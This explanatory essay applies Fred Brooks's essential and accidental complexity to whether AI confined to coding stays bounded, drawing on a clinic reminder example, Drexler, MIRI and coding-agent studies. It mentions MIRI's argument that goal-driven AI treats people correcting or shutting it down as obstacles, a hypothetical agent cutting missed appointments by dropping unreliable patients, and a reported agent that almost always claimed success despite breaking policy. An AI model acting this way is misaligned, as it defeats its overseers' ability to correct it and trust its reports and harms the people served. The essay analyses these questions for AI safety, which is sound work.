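# Does the hard part of software lie outside the code? Brooks's essential and accidental complexity and the confinement of AI

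## What is the argument, and why does it matter for confining AI?

Essential and accidental complexity are software engineering terms for two kinds of difficulty in building programs. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the American computer scientist Fred Brooks separated the work of devising what a program must be from the work of expressing it in a programming language. Accidental complexity comes from present tools and notations, and better tools could in principle remove it. Essential complexity belongs to the problem and the software's conceptual design, and it remains whatever tools the programmer uses. Requirements engineers, who study how to find out and record what software should do, added that what people want from software keeps changing and much of it goes unsaid.

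These ideas now bear on AI safety. AI systems now write, test and repair programs over many steps, and some people hope that very capable AI could be safe if its work stayed within a technical domain. Code is an obvious candidate. Whether that would work depends on where the difficulty of programming lies. If most of it lies with users, institutions and laws, then an AI that works only on code can do only part of the job, and people or other systems have to do the rest.

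### A clinic that wants fewer missed appointments

A small clinic loses hours every week because patients do not turn up. The manager goes to a programmer, and they agree that the goal is fewer missed appointments. To reach it, they decide that a program will text each patient 24 hours before the visit.

The manager's request comes from a need, which is what people want changed in the world, whether or not anyone has stated it. Here the need is presumably that sick people get seen and doctors do not sit idle. The requirement is a stated condition in the world that the software should bring about, in this case fewer missed appointments. The specification describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. Here it is one sentence: send a text to the number on file 24 hours before each visit. The clinic also relies on a world assumption, a fact about people and surroundings that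 must be true for software that meets the specification to also meet the requirement. The clinic assumes that patients read texts sent to the number on file.

Suppose the programmer makes no mistakes and every message goes out on time, but three months later the number of missed appointments has hardly changed. A receptionist calls some of the patients who missed theirs. Many changed their numbers years ago, one family shares a single phone, and several patients read the reminder but stayed home because the morning bus no longer runs. None of these problems is in the code, so a faster programmer would only have got the clinic to the same result sooner. The receptionist was doing what requirements engineers call elicitation, which means finding out what clients and users need through interviews, observation or prototypes.

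### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that uses tools to write, run and change software over many steps. Its core is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reads and writes files, executes commands, runs tests, takes in the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples of coding agents. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a count by Li and colleagues of over 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from five such agents within six months, across more than 61,000 projects.

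The clinic's specification suits this loop well. A test can check whether a message goes out 24 hours before a visit, and if the program fails, the agent can correct it and try again. But the agent can't learn from any test in the project's files whether a patient has a new phone.

### The hope for a bounded AI

Confinement means limiting an AI system's tasks, information and effects to a particular domain, in this case code. A confined agent at the clinic would receive the specification, the program's files and some invented patient records. It would work in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from live systems. A person would decide whether the finished program texts real patients.

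In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, asks how anyone could contain a system built to keep getting smarter than people, and reports that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. He proposes building systems for specific domains, with real restrictions on their autonomy, and expects these to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He gives little argument for that expectation. His leading example, medical diagnosis, is hardly cut off from the world, and he does not discuss programming.

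*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a more developed version of the argument, and one closer to software. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a task with limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. He separates basic AI technology, such as algorithms, training methods and development tools, from the applications that people build with it. AI systems could improve the basic technology in a fast loop while people set objectives and monitor from outside. He argues that this loop need not connect directly to applications, so it need not affect the world directly. He also argues that the limits will tend to hold, because activity that strays from the task reduces efficiency, and the process of developing and selecting systems will tend to eliminate it.

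Drexler's argument, however, is about the research loop and does not extend to all code. The clinic's reminder program is an application, and Drexler accepts that applications typically affect people directly, that many need extensive human involvement, and that they raise concerns his argument does not cover. On his account, writing the reminder program may well be a bounded task, but it still has consequences for patients.

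### Why others expect AI to steer outcomes

The opposite expectation is based on how a capable AI would choose its actions. Outcome-steering means choosing actions for the state of the world one expects them to produce. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes one method, backward chaining, which starts from the desired outcome, works out which intermediate events would bring it about, and repeats this until it reaches an action one can take now.

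The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, claims that AI beyond the human level will very likely act in this way. Its 2025 text *The Problem* argues that the world is large and surprising and keeps upsetting plans, so a system that completes long tasks must be good at foreseeing and getting round obstacles, and must also be disposed to keep going. MIRI calls this combination goal-oriented behaviour and says it requires no humanlike desires. In MIRI's argument, the same combination makes the system both useful and dangerous, because a person who tries to correct its goal or switch it off becomes another obstacle to that goal. MIRI bases this argument mainly on what long tasks require. It offers little evidence from language models, chiefly that OpenAI's o1 did more long-term planning and acted more tenaciously than earlier models.

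Both texts bring up chess, which shows that a program can steer outcomes and still be confined. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, plans ahead, adapts to any reply and never stops trying to win, but it threatens nobody because it steers only what happens on the board. Arbital notes that many narrow AI programs are like this. A coding agent that tries one repair after another until the tests pass is also steering an outcome, the state of a test suite. The hope for a safe AI programmer is that the outcomes it steers can likewise be confined to code. But unlike the rules of chess, which determine who has won, the clinic's tests determine only whether the messages go out.

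*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* objects more bluntly that developers cannot limit a general AI by domain. It compares this to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because it considers the ability to engineer nanotechnology and the ability to deceive to be in some sense the same ability. If that is right, nobody can make a very capable AI programmer safe by keeping it ignorant or inept outside programming. Developers could still, at least in principle, confine the system by access, giving it narrow tasks and few permissions despite its wide abilities. Drexler explicitly allows for broad world knowledge in a system with a bounded task. It is harder to say whether these limits would hold against a system able to plan its way around them.

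### The argument in four steps

Put together, the claims about software and the claims about AI give the following argument.

1. The difficulty of software has an essential part and an accidental part.
2. The essential part lies largely in the world, with users, institutions, laws and other systems.
3. AI automates the accidental part.
4. Therefore either people keep the essential part and the AI stays bounded, or the effort to automate the essential part as well draws the AI into the world.

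No author appears to have applied Brooks to confinement in this way, so the argument combines claims that different people made for different purposes. The first and third premises come from software researchers. *The Specification Paradox* (2026), for instance, applies Brooks's distinction to AI tools and concludes that they reduce the work of implementation, while understanding the problem, defining requirements and validating the result still depend largely on human expertise. The paper is about how engineers should work and does not discuss AI safety. The reasons the argument matters come from MIRI and Drexler, whose own arguments do not rest on Brooks.

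The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also the one the software writers support least uniformly. Essential complexity includes world-facing difficulty, which comes from users, institutions, laws and other systems, and design difficulty, which lies in the software's own conceptual structure. The clinic's stale phone numbers are an example of world-facing difficulty. Arranging the program so that somebody can later add a second reminder without breaking the appointment calendar is a design difficulty, which an AI could in principle master by working only with the code.

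*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) lists work that AI does not remove, including both work with people, such as understanding users' needs and negotiating trade-offs, and design work, such as creating abstractions and preserving modularity. The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI tools for legal research, emphasises design. It draws on Brooks to argue that the expensive part of software is understanding a system well enough to change it safely. The essay cites a 2026 study of more than 300,000 AI-written code changes, over 15 per cent of which introduced at least one new problem. Nearly nine in ten of those problems were structural flaws that pass the tests but make later changes harder. Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist quoted in MIT's *Can AI really code?*, also objects that popular accounts reduce the profession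 to "someone hands you a spec for a little function and you implement it". But the broader work described in the article includes reworking old designs and moving millions of lines from one programming language to another, which is still largely work on code. If most of the remaining difficulty is in work like this, a confined AI could do a good deal more than the argument implies.

The clinic illustrates the two outcomes in step 4. In the first, the receptionist makes the calls, the manager decides that reminders should go to a relative when a patient has no working number, and the agent changes the program. In the second, the clinic asks the agent to lower the missed-appointment figure and gives it access to the telephone line, the calendar and the patient records. The agent can then ring absentees, correct phone numbers and move visits to times when the bus runs. It can also lower the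 figure by removing unreliable patients from the list, which would satisfy the requirement but work against the need behind it.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, expect the second outcome eventually. They grant that AI will at first shift engineers' time towards defining the scope of applications, planning features and coordinating teams. But they think full automation would require a "drop-in remote worker" that can take on nearly every responsibility a person can carry out at a computer. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for training AI on such work, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

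Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) report in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* that people already use coding agents for tasks outside programming, including tax preparation and personal notes, and point out that office work takes place in software anyway. To see how far agents could go beyond programming, they built a fictional company in Odoo, a program firms use to record orders, stock, purchases and staff. The agent received a command line, database credentials and tasks such as supplying two customers with chairs within set deadlines, budgets and a minimum profit margin. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80 per cent on ten easy scenarios, but performance broke down as the number of constraints grew.

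Some of the failures lay in connecting the code to the business. Under a policy of ordering only from American vendors, the agent picked vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database recorded each vendor's country. It almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to uneven feedback, because a malformed command produces an error message but a breach of company policy usually produces no response. The clinic's program has the same gap in feedback, since nothing in the code fails when a patient ignores a text.

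The test covered only 20 scenarios and used two models from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The set-up is more instructive, because the agent could write and run code but had no tools made for business. It needed only credentials and a different instruction to go from programming to handling a company's orders, which suggests that the boundary around a coding agent depends heavily on what people connect it to.

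Step 4 also leaves out some middle cases. An agent might interview the clinic's patients and draft a better specification while the manager kept the decision. It would then draw on information from well beyond the code, but its effects would still pass through a person. Contact with the world also doesn't make an AI dangerous by itself, so the argument needs a further premise that doing the world-facing work well requires outcome-steering over the world at large. MIRI's account of long tasks points towards that premise. Drexler rejects it because he thinks even a superhuman design system could discuss with its clients what they want built without pursuing goals of its own in the world.

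## What did Brooks mean by essential and accidental?

At IBM, Brooks led the development of Operating System/360, which came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. *No Silver Bullet* grew out of a study of military software that he later chaired for the US Defense Science Board. In the paper, he forecast that no single tool or technique would make programming ten times more productive, reliable or simple within ten years. He based this forecast on the division between essential and accidental difficulty. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, credits the idea to his wife, Nancy Greenwood Brooks, who had made the same division in a paper on teaching the violin.

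Brooks took the terms "essential" and "accidental" from Aristotle, for whom an accident is a property that a thing could lose and still be the same thing. A door's color is an accident, for example, because the door stays a door when somebody repaints it. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, a chapter added to the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks explained that by "accidental" he had meant something closer to "incidental," though some readers had taken it to mean random or unlucky. He also said that he did not look down on the accidental work.

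### A construct of interlocking concepts

Brooks defines the essence of a piece of software as a "construct of interlocking concepts". These concepts are the program's data sets, the relationships among data items, its algorithms, and its function calls (where one part of the program calls on another). The construct is abstract because it stays the same in any programming language, but it is also precise and detailed.

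The clinic's reminder program has such a construct. Its data sets are patients and appointments. Each appointment belongs to one patient, and a patient may have several. An algorithm picks out tomorrow's visits, and a function call passes each message to the system that sends the texts. The construct would be the same whether a programmer wrote the program in Python or Java. A misplaced bracket in the Python version is an accidental difficulty, while deciding what to send a patient with two appointments on one day is an essential one.

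Brooks's distinction also applies to mistakes. In 1995 he classed failing to recognise an exception as a conceptual flaw, and a pointer mistake, where the program looks in the wrong place in memory, as a flaw in representation. Debugging is therefore partly essential and partly accidental. He believed the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing the conceptual construct, and he thought syntax errors were trivial compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

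This definition includes only parts of software. Brooks mentions things outside software, such as patients, buses and health ministries, only when he describes four properties that make the construct hard to devise: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility.

### The four properties

Brooks argues that software is more complex for its size than perhaps anything else people build, because no two of its parts are alike. Programmers merge similar parts into one, whereas a building repeats the same window many times. A larger program therefore has more different parts, and because these interact, its complexity grows much faster than its size.

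Suppose the clinic's program records whether an appointment is booked, moved, cancelled or kept, whether the patient has received no reminder, one or two, and whether the phone number works. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or states, and the program has to behave sensibly in each. If it also records whether texts should go to a relative, there are 48. Brooks traces several familiar problems to this growth. Programs are unreliable because nobody can list all their states, they have security holes in states nobody pictured, and programmers struggle to extend them without side effects. Simplified models worked well in physics for three centuries, but they give little help here because the details they leave out are the essence.

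*Agentic Software* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If each pair of a program's *n* components may or may not interact, the number of possible patterns of interaction is 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Five components allow 1,024 patterns and ten allow about 35 trillion. The paper grants that real systems do not use them all, so the formula gives only an upper limit. It contrasts this growth with people's capacity to reason about interactions, which it treats as roughly constant. But the components in the formula are all inside the software. A machine that could keep track of more components than a person can could handle more of this kind of complexity without knowing anything about patients.

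Invisibility is also mostly a design difficulty. A floor plan lets an architect and a client see at a glance when something is missing or does not fit. Software has no shape in space, so it has no natural drawing like this. Separate diagrams can show the order in which parts run, where data flows, and which parts depend on which. Brooks describes the structure of software as several such graphs laid on top of one another. Designers therefore lose one of the mind's best tools and find it harder to explain a design to each other.

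The computer scientist David Harel objected in 1992 that good visual notations can improve the quality of engineers' thinking. Brooks replied that their views were close. He liked diagrams too, but said that a designer needs several at once and that some aspects of a program are hard to diagram. In both views, the difficulty comes from a poor match between software and human spatial imagination. An AI system that does not rely on pictures might be less hampered by this mismatch, although Brooks's work does not establish that.

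Conformity is the need for software to fit the institutions and systems around it. Brooks writes that physicists work in the faith that simple principles underlie the complexity they study. Software engineers cannot assume this, because much of the complexity they face comes from human institutions and other systems, which differ only because different people designed them. The clinic's phone company may accept messages only in its own format, the insurer may number patients differently from the clinic, and a privacy rule may forbid any mention of the doctor's speciality. Redesigning the program alone cannot remove these demands.

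Two of Brooks's correspondents thought this complexity might be more tractable. Lars Sødahl, a management consultant, wrote that most of the complexity he met in systems work was a symptom of badly functioning organisations, and that equally complex programs only preserved it. Steve Lukasik of the aerospace company Northrop suggested that even organisational complexity might follow principles. Brooks admitted he had not done the analysis Lukasik asked for, but he thought it very unlikely that the uncoordinated work of many minds would fit general rules exactly.

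Conformity is a difficulty that comes from outside the code, but some of what software must conform to is documented. A coding agent in a sandbox can learn the phone company's message format from a manual, but no manual includes the receptionist's habit of marking cancelled visits by typing an "x" before the surname.

By changeability, Brooks means that successful software has to keep changing. People who like a program try it on cases it was not made for, then ask for it to do more. Programs also outlive the machines they first ran on. Buildings change too, but people understand what it costs to move a wall, whereas software looks infinitely malleable. Brooks places software in "a cultural matrix of applications, users, laws, and machine vehicles", all of which keep changing and force the software to change with them. The clinic's staff may want to use the reminders for flu vaccinations,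 or a new law may require patients to consent to texts, and both demands start outside the code. When the phone company retires its old interface, however, the clinic mostly needs somebody to reprogram the connection, and an agent could do most of that from documents.

### How much of the essence lies in the world

Of the difficulties Brooks calls essential, conformity and changeability mainly concern the world outside the software, while complexity and invisibility are mainly matters of design. An AI could therefore master much of what he calls essential without dealing with a single user. The argument about confinement requires essential difficulty to lie largely in the world, which Brooks does not claim.

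In 1995 Brooks wrote that much of the conceptual complexity in software, though not all, comes from the arbitrary complexity of the applications themselves. On the next page he added that much of it has nothing to do with conforming to the external world and comes from the implementation, meaning the software's data structures, algorithms and connectivity. He uses "implementation" elsewhere for the accidental part, but his 1986 definition of essence lists data structures and algorithms, so here he presumably means design difficulty. This is the closest he came to weighing the two sources of complexity, and he gave no proportions.

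Another passage in the same chapter fits the confinement argument even less well. Brooks follows Dorothy Sayers, the English dramatist and detective novelist, in dividing creative work into three parts: forming a conceptual construct, implementing it in a real medium, and interacting with users in real use. He calls the first part the essence and the second the accident, but does not name the third. On a strict reading of this division, a patient who ignores a text is neither an essential nor an accidental difficulty.

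Brooks still held this view in 2007. According to InfoQ's *No Silver Bullet Summary* (2008), he said on a software conference panel that year that the essence is the conceptual structure of the software itself, apart from any implementation of it. The software designer Martin Fowler, also on the panel, played the werewolf, which in Brooks's essay stands for an innocent-looking project that turns into a disaster. In that role, Fowler argued that the biggest difficulty in software development is communication between the people who write software and the people they write it for. Many programmers also place the main difficulty outside the software, but Brooks did not define the essence that way.

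Recent writers on AI use whichever part of Brooks's definition suits their argument. *The Specification Paradox* locates essential complexity in the problem, including its domain constraints, requirements and evolving objectives. *Agentic Software* also calls it inherent to the problem, but measures it by the interactions between a program's components.

Brooks gives some support to the world-facing reading when he calls deciding precisely what to build the hardest single part of building a software system. He includes the interfaces to people, machines and other software in that part, though it could still be a small share of the total work.

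Brooks's account of the software architect, the person responsible for how a product appears to its users, gives a better reason to doubt that design can do without users. He calls the architect the user's agent, and holds that a good product gives every user a coherent mental picture of what it does. He tells design teams to write down who their users are, what they need, what they think they need and what they want. By this standard, an AI that arranges the clinic's program elegantly but misunderstands the receptionist's day may produce a poor design. Brooks did not insist that architects ask users, though, because he thought surveys of a large and varied public were dubious and expensive. He advised architects to write down guesses instead, so that colleagues could dispute them. A confined AI could make such guesses too, but someone with access to the users would have to find out which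 were wrong.

### AI and automatic programming in 1986

Brooks considered AI as a possible silver bullet and rejected it. He took two definitions from the computer scientist David Parnas. The broad one defines AI as the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. Brooks objected that work fitting this definition shared no common set of techniques. Methods for recognising speech had little to do with methods for recognising images, and he could not see how either would change programming.

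On the narrow definition, AI meant programs that follow rules of thumb gathered from human experts. These programs, called expert systems, have a rule base, which holds what the experts know, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from it. Brooks thought expert systems could help somewhat. He imagined a testing adviser that starts out like a pilot's checklist and gives more specific advice as people add rules about the program under test. Beginners would gain most, because they could draw on the experience of the best programmers. But somebody would first have to find experts who know why they do what they do, and then extract that knowledge.

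Brooks had less hope for "automatic programming", in which a computer generates a program from a statement of the problem. People had been predicting it for almost 40 years. Parnas held that the phrase had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than those then available, and that in most cases somebody still has to specify the method of solution. Brooks accepted a few exceptions, such as generators for sorting programs and some systems for integrating differential equations. In those cases a few parameters describe the problem, many methods of solution exist, and analysts have worked out rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine extending this to ordinary software.

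This part of Brooks's paper is now dated. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*, a programmer's essay, points out that people can now see the generalisation that Brooks could not, since language models produce many kinds of programs from a description. His complaint that AI techniques do not carry over from one problem to another is also much weaker now, because the same model can write code for a clinic, a bank or a game.

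His main reason for scepticism has held up better. Brooks wrote that the hard thing about building software is deciding what one wants to say, so making it easier to express can bring only marginal gains. This limits an AI that helps people express programs, but not one that works on the conceptual construct. Nothing in the 1986 paper shows that only a person can do that work, and Brooks did not call a difficulty essential to mean that a machine could never take it on.

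smartmic (2025), in *No AI Silver Bullet*, denies that language models can do this. The blog post argues that a great designer holds a clear model of the whole problem in mind, whereas a language model imitates examples of mixed quality and loses track of one consideration while attending to another. It reports no test of the claim, and it concerns the systems of 2025.

### Why the specification still needs debugging

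Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification describes. Brooks thought it powerful, and very important for the secure core of an operating system, for example, but he did not expect it to save labour. In 1986 people had verified only a few substantial programs, and mathematical proofs can contain errors too. His more basic objection was that even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. He thought the hardest part of the task was arriving at a complete and consistent specification, and that much of the essence of building a program was "the debugging of the specification".

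An AI could do part of this debugging from inside the code. Suppose the clinic wants a text sent exactly 24 hours before every visit, but no texts sent before eight in the morning. These requirements conflict for any visit at half past seven in the morning, and an AI could discover that from the specification alone. Checking for contradictions would not reveal that the specification overlooks families who share a phone, because nothing in it rules out such families.

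Brooks thought that clients usually could not supply what is missing, because they do not know what they want or which questions they must answer, and have almost never thought about the problem in the detail that a program requires. Even a request to make the new system work like the old paper one is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that.

Brooks holds that clients cannot specify a modern product completely, precisely and correctly, even with an engineer's help, until they have built and tried some versions of it. He reasons that people find it hard to imagine from a description how software will act, so patient questioning alone won't draw out all the answers. The clinic's manager may approve the sentence about texting each patient 24 hours before a visit, and notice only when she sees the program run that a patient with three appointments in one morning gets three texts.

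Brooks offers this as a judgement from experience and gives no data for it. If he is right, a confined AI programmer can't work from a single specification handed over at the start. Someone has to show each version to its intended users and report back what they think. He drew a similar lesson about how organisations bought software in his day, when they fixed the specification, took bids, had the system built, and then installed it. He thought this procedure rested on a false assumption and caused many of their problems.

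### Four ways to attack the essence

Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of a programmer's time, so he looked there for gains. His 1986 paper recommends four ways to address the difficulty of the conceptual work: buying software, rapid prototyping, growing software incrementally, and training great designers. In 1995 he complained that some readers had taken him to mean that nobody could do anything about essential difficulty.

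Brooks writes that the most radical way to construct software is not to construct it at all, but to buy it. In 1986, a $100,000 package cost about as much as a programmer for a year, and the buyer had it immediately. In the 1950s and 1960s, firms had refused standard payroll packages because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s they were buying them, although the packages had become only a little more flexible and the firms' needs had, if anything, grown more diverse. Brooks attributes the change to cheaper computers. A firm that paid $2 million for a computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted its procedures. A firm with a $50,000 computer could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit the package.

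This history complicates the claim that someone always has to deal with world-facing difficulty by finding out what people want, because organisations can remove some of it by adapting themselves to the software. Brooks later learned that they had needed to adapt a little less than he thought. Ivan Selin, the chairman of American Management Systems, wrote to him that users saw packages as easier to customise than he had acknowledged in his 1986 paper. Brooks conceded that he had underestimated both how far buyers could customise packages and how much this mattered.

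In 1995 Brooks added the reuse of program parts as another way to avoid building software. He agreed enthusiastically with the software engineer Brad Cox that interchangeable components address the essential difficulty, but he saw much less reuse than people had hoped for. He estimated that a reusable component takes about three times the effort of one made for a single use. Programmers also have to learn what the components do, and some libraries already had more than 3,000, many with 10 to 20 settings. Brooks considered this learning a large part of the intellectual barrier to reuse. It doesn't involve clients, and it should be easier for a language model trained on large amounts of code than for a person.

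Rapid prototyping follows from what Brooks says about clients, and of his four proposals it depends most directly on people outside the code. A prototype simulates the important interfaces and performs the main functions, but it may be slow and usually ignores exceptions and invalid input. Brooks says its purpose is to make the conceptual structure real so that the client can test whether it is consistent and usable. AI tools have made prototypes much quicker to produce, but *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* remarks that the tools often build something the user did not mean.

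Brooks took the idea of growing software from the computer scientist Harlan Mills. Developers first get a program running that does nothing useful except call a set of empty parts, and then fill in the parts one at a time. They have a working system at every stage and can easily go back a step. Brooks had his own students work this way and found that teams could grow much more complex systems in four months than they could build. He noticed that enthusiasm jumped when a graphics program put its first picture on the screen, even if the picture was only a rectangle. The method helps with design because each addition has to fit what already works. It also helps with the requirements if users try the program as it grows.

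Brooks thought that the most important single effort was to develop great designers. Good practices can turn poor designs into good ones, he argues, but great designs come from great designers, and the gap between great and average designers is nearly tenfold. He contrasts Unix and Pascal, which were each designed by one or a few people, with Cobol and MS-DOS, which in his view excited nobody. He wants organisations to look for great designers early, give each a mentor and a career plan, and reward them as well as they reward managers. He says the best designers produce structures that are faster, smaller, simpler and cleaner, and do so with less effort. These advantages are mostly technical, and an AI could work towards all of them inside a sandbox, although somebody would still have to tell it what the clinic wanted.

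## How much can be gained by automating only the accidental part?

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks treats the time a programming task takes as the sum of the times spent on its components, where each component's time is how often it occurs multiplied by how long it takes each time. A tool that speeds up one component doesn't change the others, so the whole task can never take less time than the others do. Brooks therefore expected only marginal gains from better ways of expressing a program.

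### The speed-up formula

Brooks's sum becomes a formula if one sorts the components into accidental and essential work. Let *a* be the accidental share of the total time, so that the essential share is 1 − *a*. A tool that does the accidental work *s* times as fast cuts that share to *a*/*s* and leaves the essential share alone. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

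Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run on many processors at once. The factor stays below 1/(1 − *a*) however large *s* becomes.

Suppose the clinic's programmer spends five days working out with the manager what reminders to send to whom, and five more writing the program. An agent that writes code ten times as fast cuts the writing to half a day, so the job takes five and a half days instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even an agent that writes code instantly leaves the five days with the manager, so faster coding alone can at most double the speed of the whole job.

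The table gives the speed-up of the whole task for several accidental shares.

| Accidental share of the time | Accidental work twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| One half | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

The bottom rows differ little when the tool is only twice as fast, but enormously when it is instant. A badly wrong estimate of *a* that could go unnoticed with weak tools therefore matters a great deal with coding agents.

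The one-sixth row comes from a rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks advised managers to schedule a third of a project for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing the components and a quarter for testing the whole system. Some sceptics quote the coding figure against AI tools, since a tool that removed all the coding would speed up such a project only 1.2 times. But accidental work also includes some of the testing, which takes up half of Brooks's schedule and partly deals with slips in the code. If an agent made both coding and testing instant, the automated share would be two thirds and the limit would be three times. The limit on Brooks's own terms lies between 1.2 and three times, because he counted testing the concepts as essential.

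### A share without a measurement

In 1995 Brooks estimated that the accidental part, *a*, was "now down to about half or less of the total". He called this an opinion that measurement could in principle correct, and added that nobody had told him, publicly or privately, that the share was as large as nine tenths. His forecast was about tenfold gains, and the formula allows a tenfold gain from tools only if *a* is at least 0.9. The forecast could therefore be right even if his estimate of one half were far too low.

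Measuring the share would be harder than Brooks's remark suggests. A timesheet can show how many hours developers spend coding, testing or in meetings, but each of these activities mixes the two kinds of difficulty. While writing the clinic's program, a programmer may notice that nobody has decided what to do about families who share a phone. In a meeting, the same programmer may spend an hour arguing about which programming language to use. Someone would have to sort the hours by kind of difficulty, and people disagree about how to do that.

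In *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992), David Harel imagined Brooks writing his 1986 essay in 1952, and used this to argue against separating essence from accident at all. Brooks replied that nobody could have made the argument in 1952, because accidental difficulties dominated programming then and later tools removed most of them. This reply defends the essay, but it also makes *a* depend on the date. To estimate in 1952 how much of the work better tools could remove, a programmer would have had to foresee those tools.

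Harel also thought the ten-year limit in Brooks's forecast was arbitrary. Brooks answered that people promoting silver bullets promised quick results, and that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), objects that a tenfold gain conflicts with Brooks's estimate that half the work is accidental, which would permanently limit the gain from tools to a factor of two. Brooks could reply that part of the tenfold gain would come from his four ways of attacking the essence, such as buying software instead of writing it. But Luu's objection is partly fair, because Brooks moves between a modest claim about single inventions and a very strong claim about all tools together.

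### Luu's objection

Luu, a programmer, argues that nobody can know the accidental share in advance, because any limit on what tools can achieve would have to account for problems that no sensible person attempts today because the tools make them hopeless. His example comes from his own job, where he queried data on how his employer's software used computing resources. Each query took about a year of processor time, spread over enough machines to finish in minutes. By his reckoning, this would have needed ten Cray-2 supercomputers in 1986, and by one count the manufacturer built only 27. No programmer in 1986 would have considered the task, so an estimate from that year could not have included the accidental difficulty that ruled it out.

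Luu also reviews the kinds of tools that Brooks thought could improve little further. Brooks believed high-level languages had already delivered most of their benefit, shortly before scripting languages and languages that manage memory automatically came to be used for much of programming. Brooks also expected little from faster hardware. Luu points to the development of Windows 2000, more than a decade after the essay, when about 1,400 developers and 1,700 testers could combine at most 100 changes a day, and on bad days none. He thinks better version control (the software that keeps track of everyone's changes), better testing and faster machines could have made that work at least ten times as productive.

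In one task from his own work, he downloaded a large number of log files, which record what computers have been doing, and sorted their contents. The sorting program took a few minutes to write with a modern language and a ready-made library. He thinks he would have been lucky to finish it in an hour in 1986. He still considers almost all of the remaining work accidental, because an ordinary search command would have been enough if the logs had followed a more uniform format. For the resource queries, he finds it unbelievable that more than 1 per cent of the complexity was essential. If 1 per cent was essential, the formula gives a maximum gain of 100 times.

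Luu had an advantage in these tasks that most programmers lack, because he was his own client. He knew what he wanted to find out, he could tell at once whether a chart answered his question, and nobody else had to change their behaviour for the result to be useful. The clinic's programmer has none of these advantages. Luu also estimated his 1 per cent afterwards, for two tasks he picked himself, so the figure can refute the claim that half the work is always essential, but it is weak evidence about software in general.

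The answer also depends on how Luu classifies the work. Brooks would count the irregular log formats as essential, under conformity, because other people designed those systems. Luu counts the same irregularity as accidental, because somebody could have set the logs up differently. He acknowledges that readers classify these things differently, and quotes the programmer Michael Feathers, who said that one person's essential complexity is another's accidental complexity. Luu also objects that Brooks accepts that buying a component reduces essential difficulty, yet expects little further gain from programming languages. A tool for matching patterns in text saves the programmer the same thinking whether it comes as a separate package or as part of a language.

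In *Out of the Tar Pit* (2006), Ben Moseley and Peter Marks defined essential complexity more narrowly than Brooks, as only the complexity that belongs to the problem as the users see it. Anything the users have never heard of, such as a loop counter, is accidental, and so is anything a team would not have to deal with in an ideal world, such as tricks to make slow computers fast enough. Moseley and Marks therefore rejected the idea that most of the complexity in large systems is essential. Under their definition, much of what Brooks called essential is accidental, including a good deal of design difficulty. The remaining essential complexity is much closer to the users, as the confinement argument requires, but there is less of it.

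For confinement, the useful number is the world-facing share of the time, *w*, rather than either version of *a*. An agent that works only on code can speed up accidental work and may also speed up design, which Brooks counted as essential, but it cannot speed up world-facing work. The most it can speed up the whole project is therefore 1/*w* times. If half of a project were accidental, a quarter design and a quarter world-facing, Brooks's limit would be two times and the confined agent's limit would be four. Those proportions are invented, and nobody has measured *w* any better than *a*.

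None of these objections refutes the formula, because it is only arithmetic about a fixed task. It assumes that somebody knows the shares, that the task stays the same when the tools improve, and that speeding up one part doesn't change the time the other part takes. Luu's examples undermine the first two assumptions, and data from the spread of coding agents bear on the third.

### From code to releases

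Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit and run code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a finished pull request. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

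The effects shrink with each step from code to product. With the effects of all three generations combined, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes). They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that go to users. The paper's summary gives the commit and release figures as rises of 180 and 30 per cent.

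If we treat commits as the accidental work and releases as the whole job, then *s* is 2.8 and the overall speed-up is 1.3, so the formula gives an *a* of about 0.36. On that assumption, instant coding would make such developers at most 1.6 times as productive.

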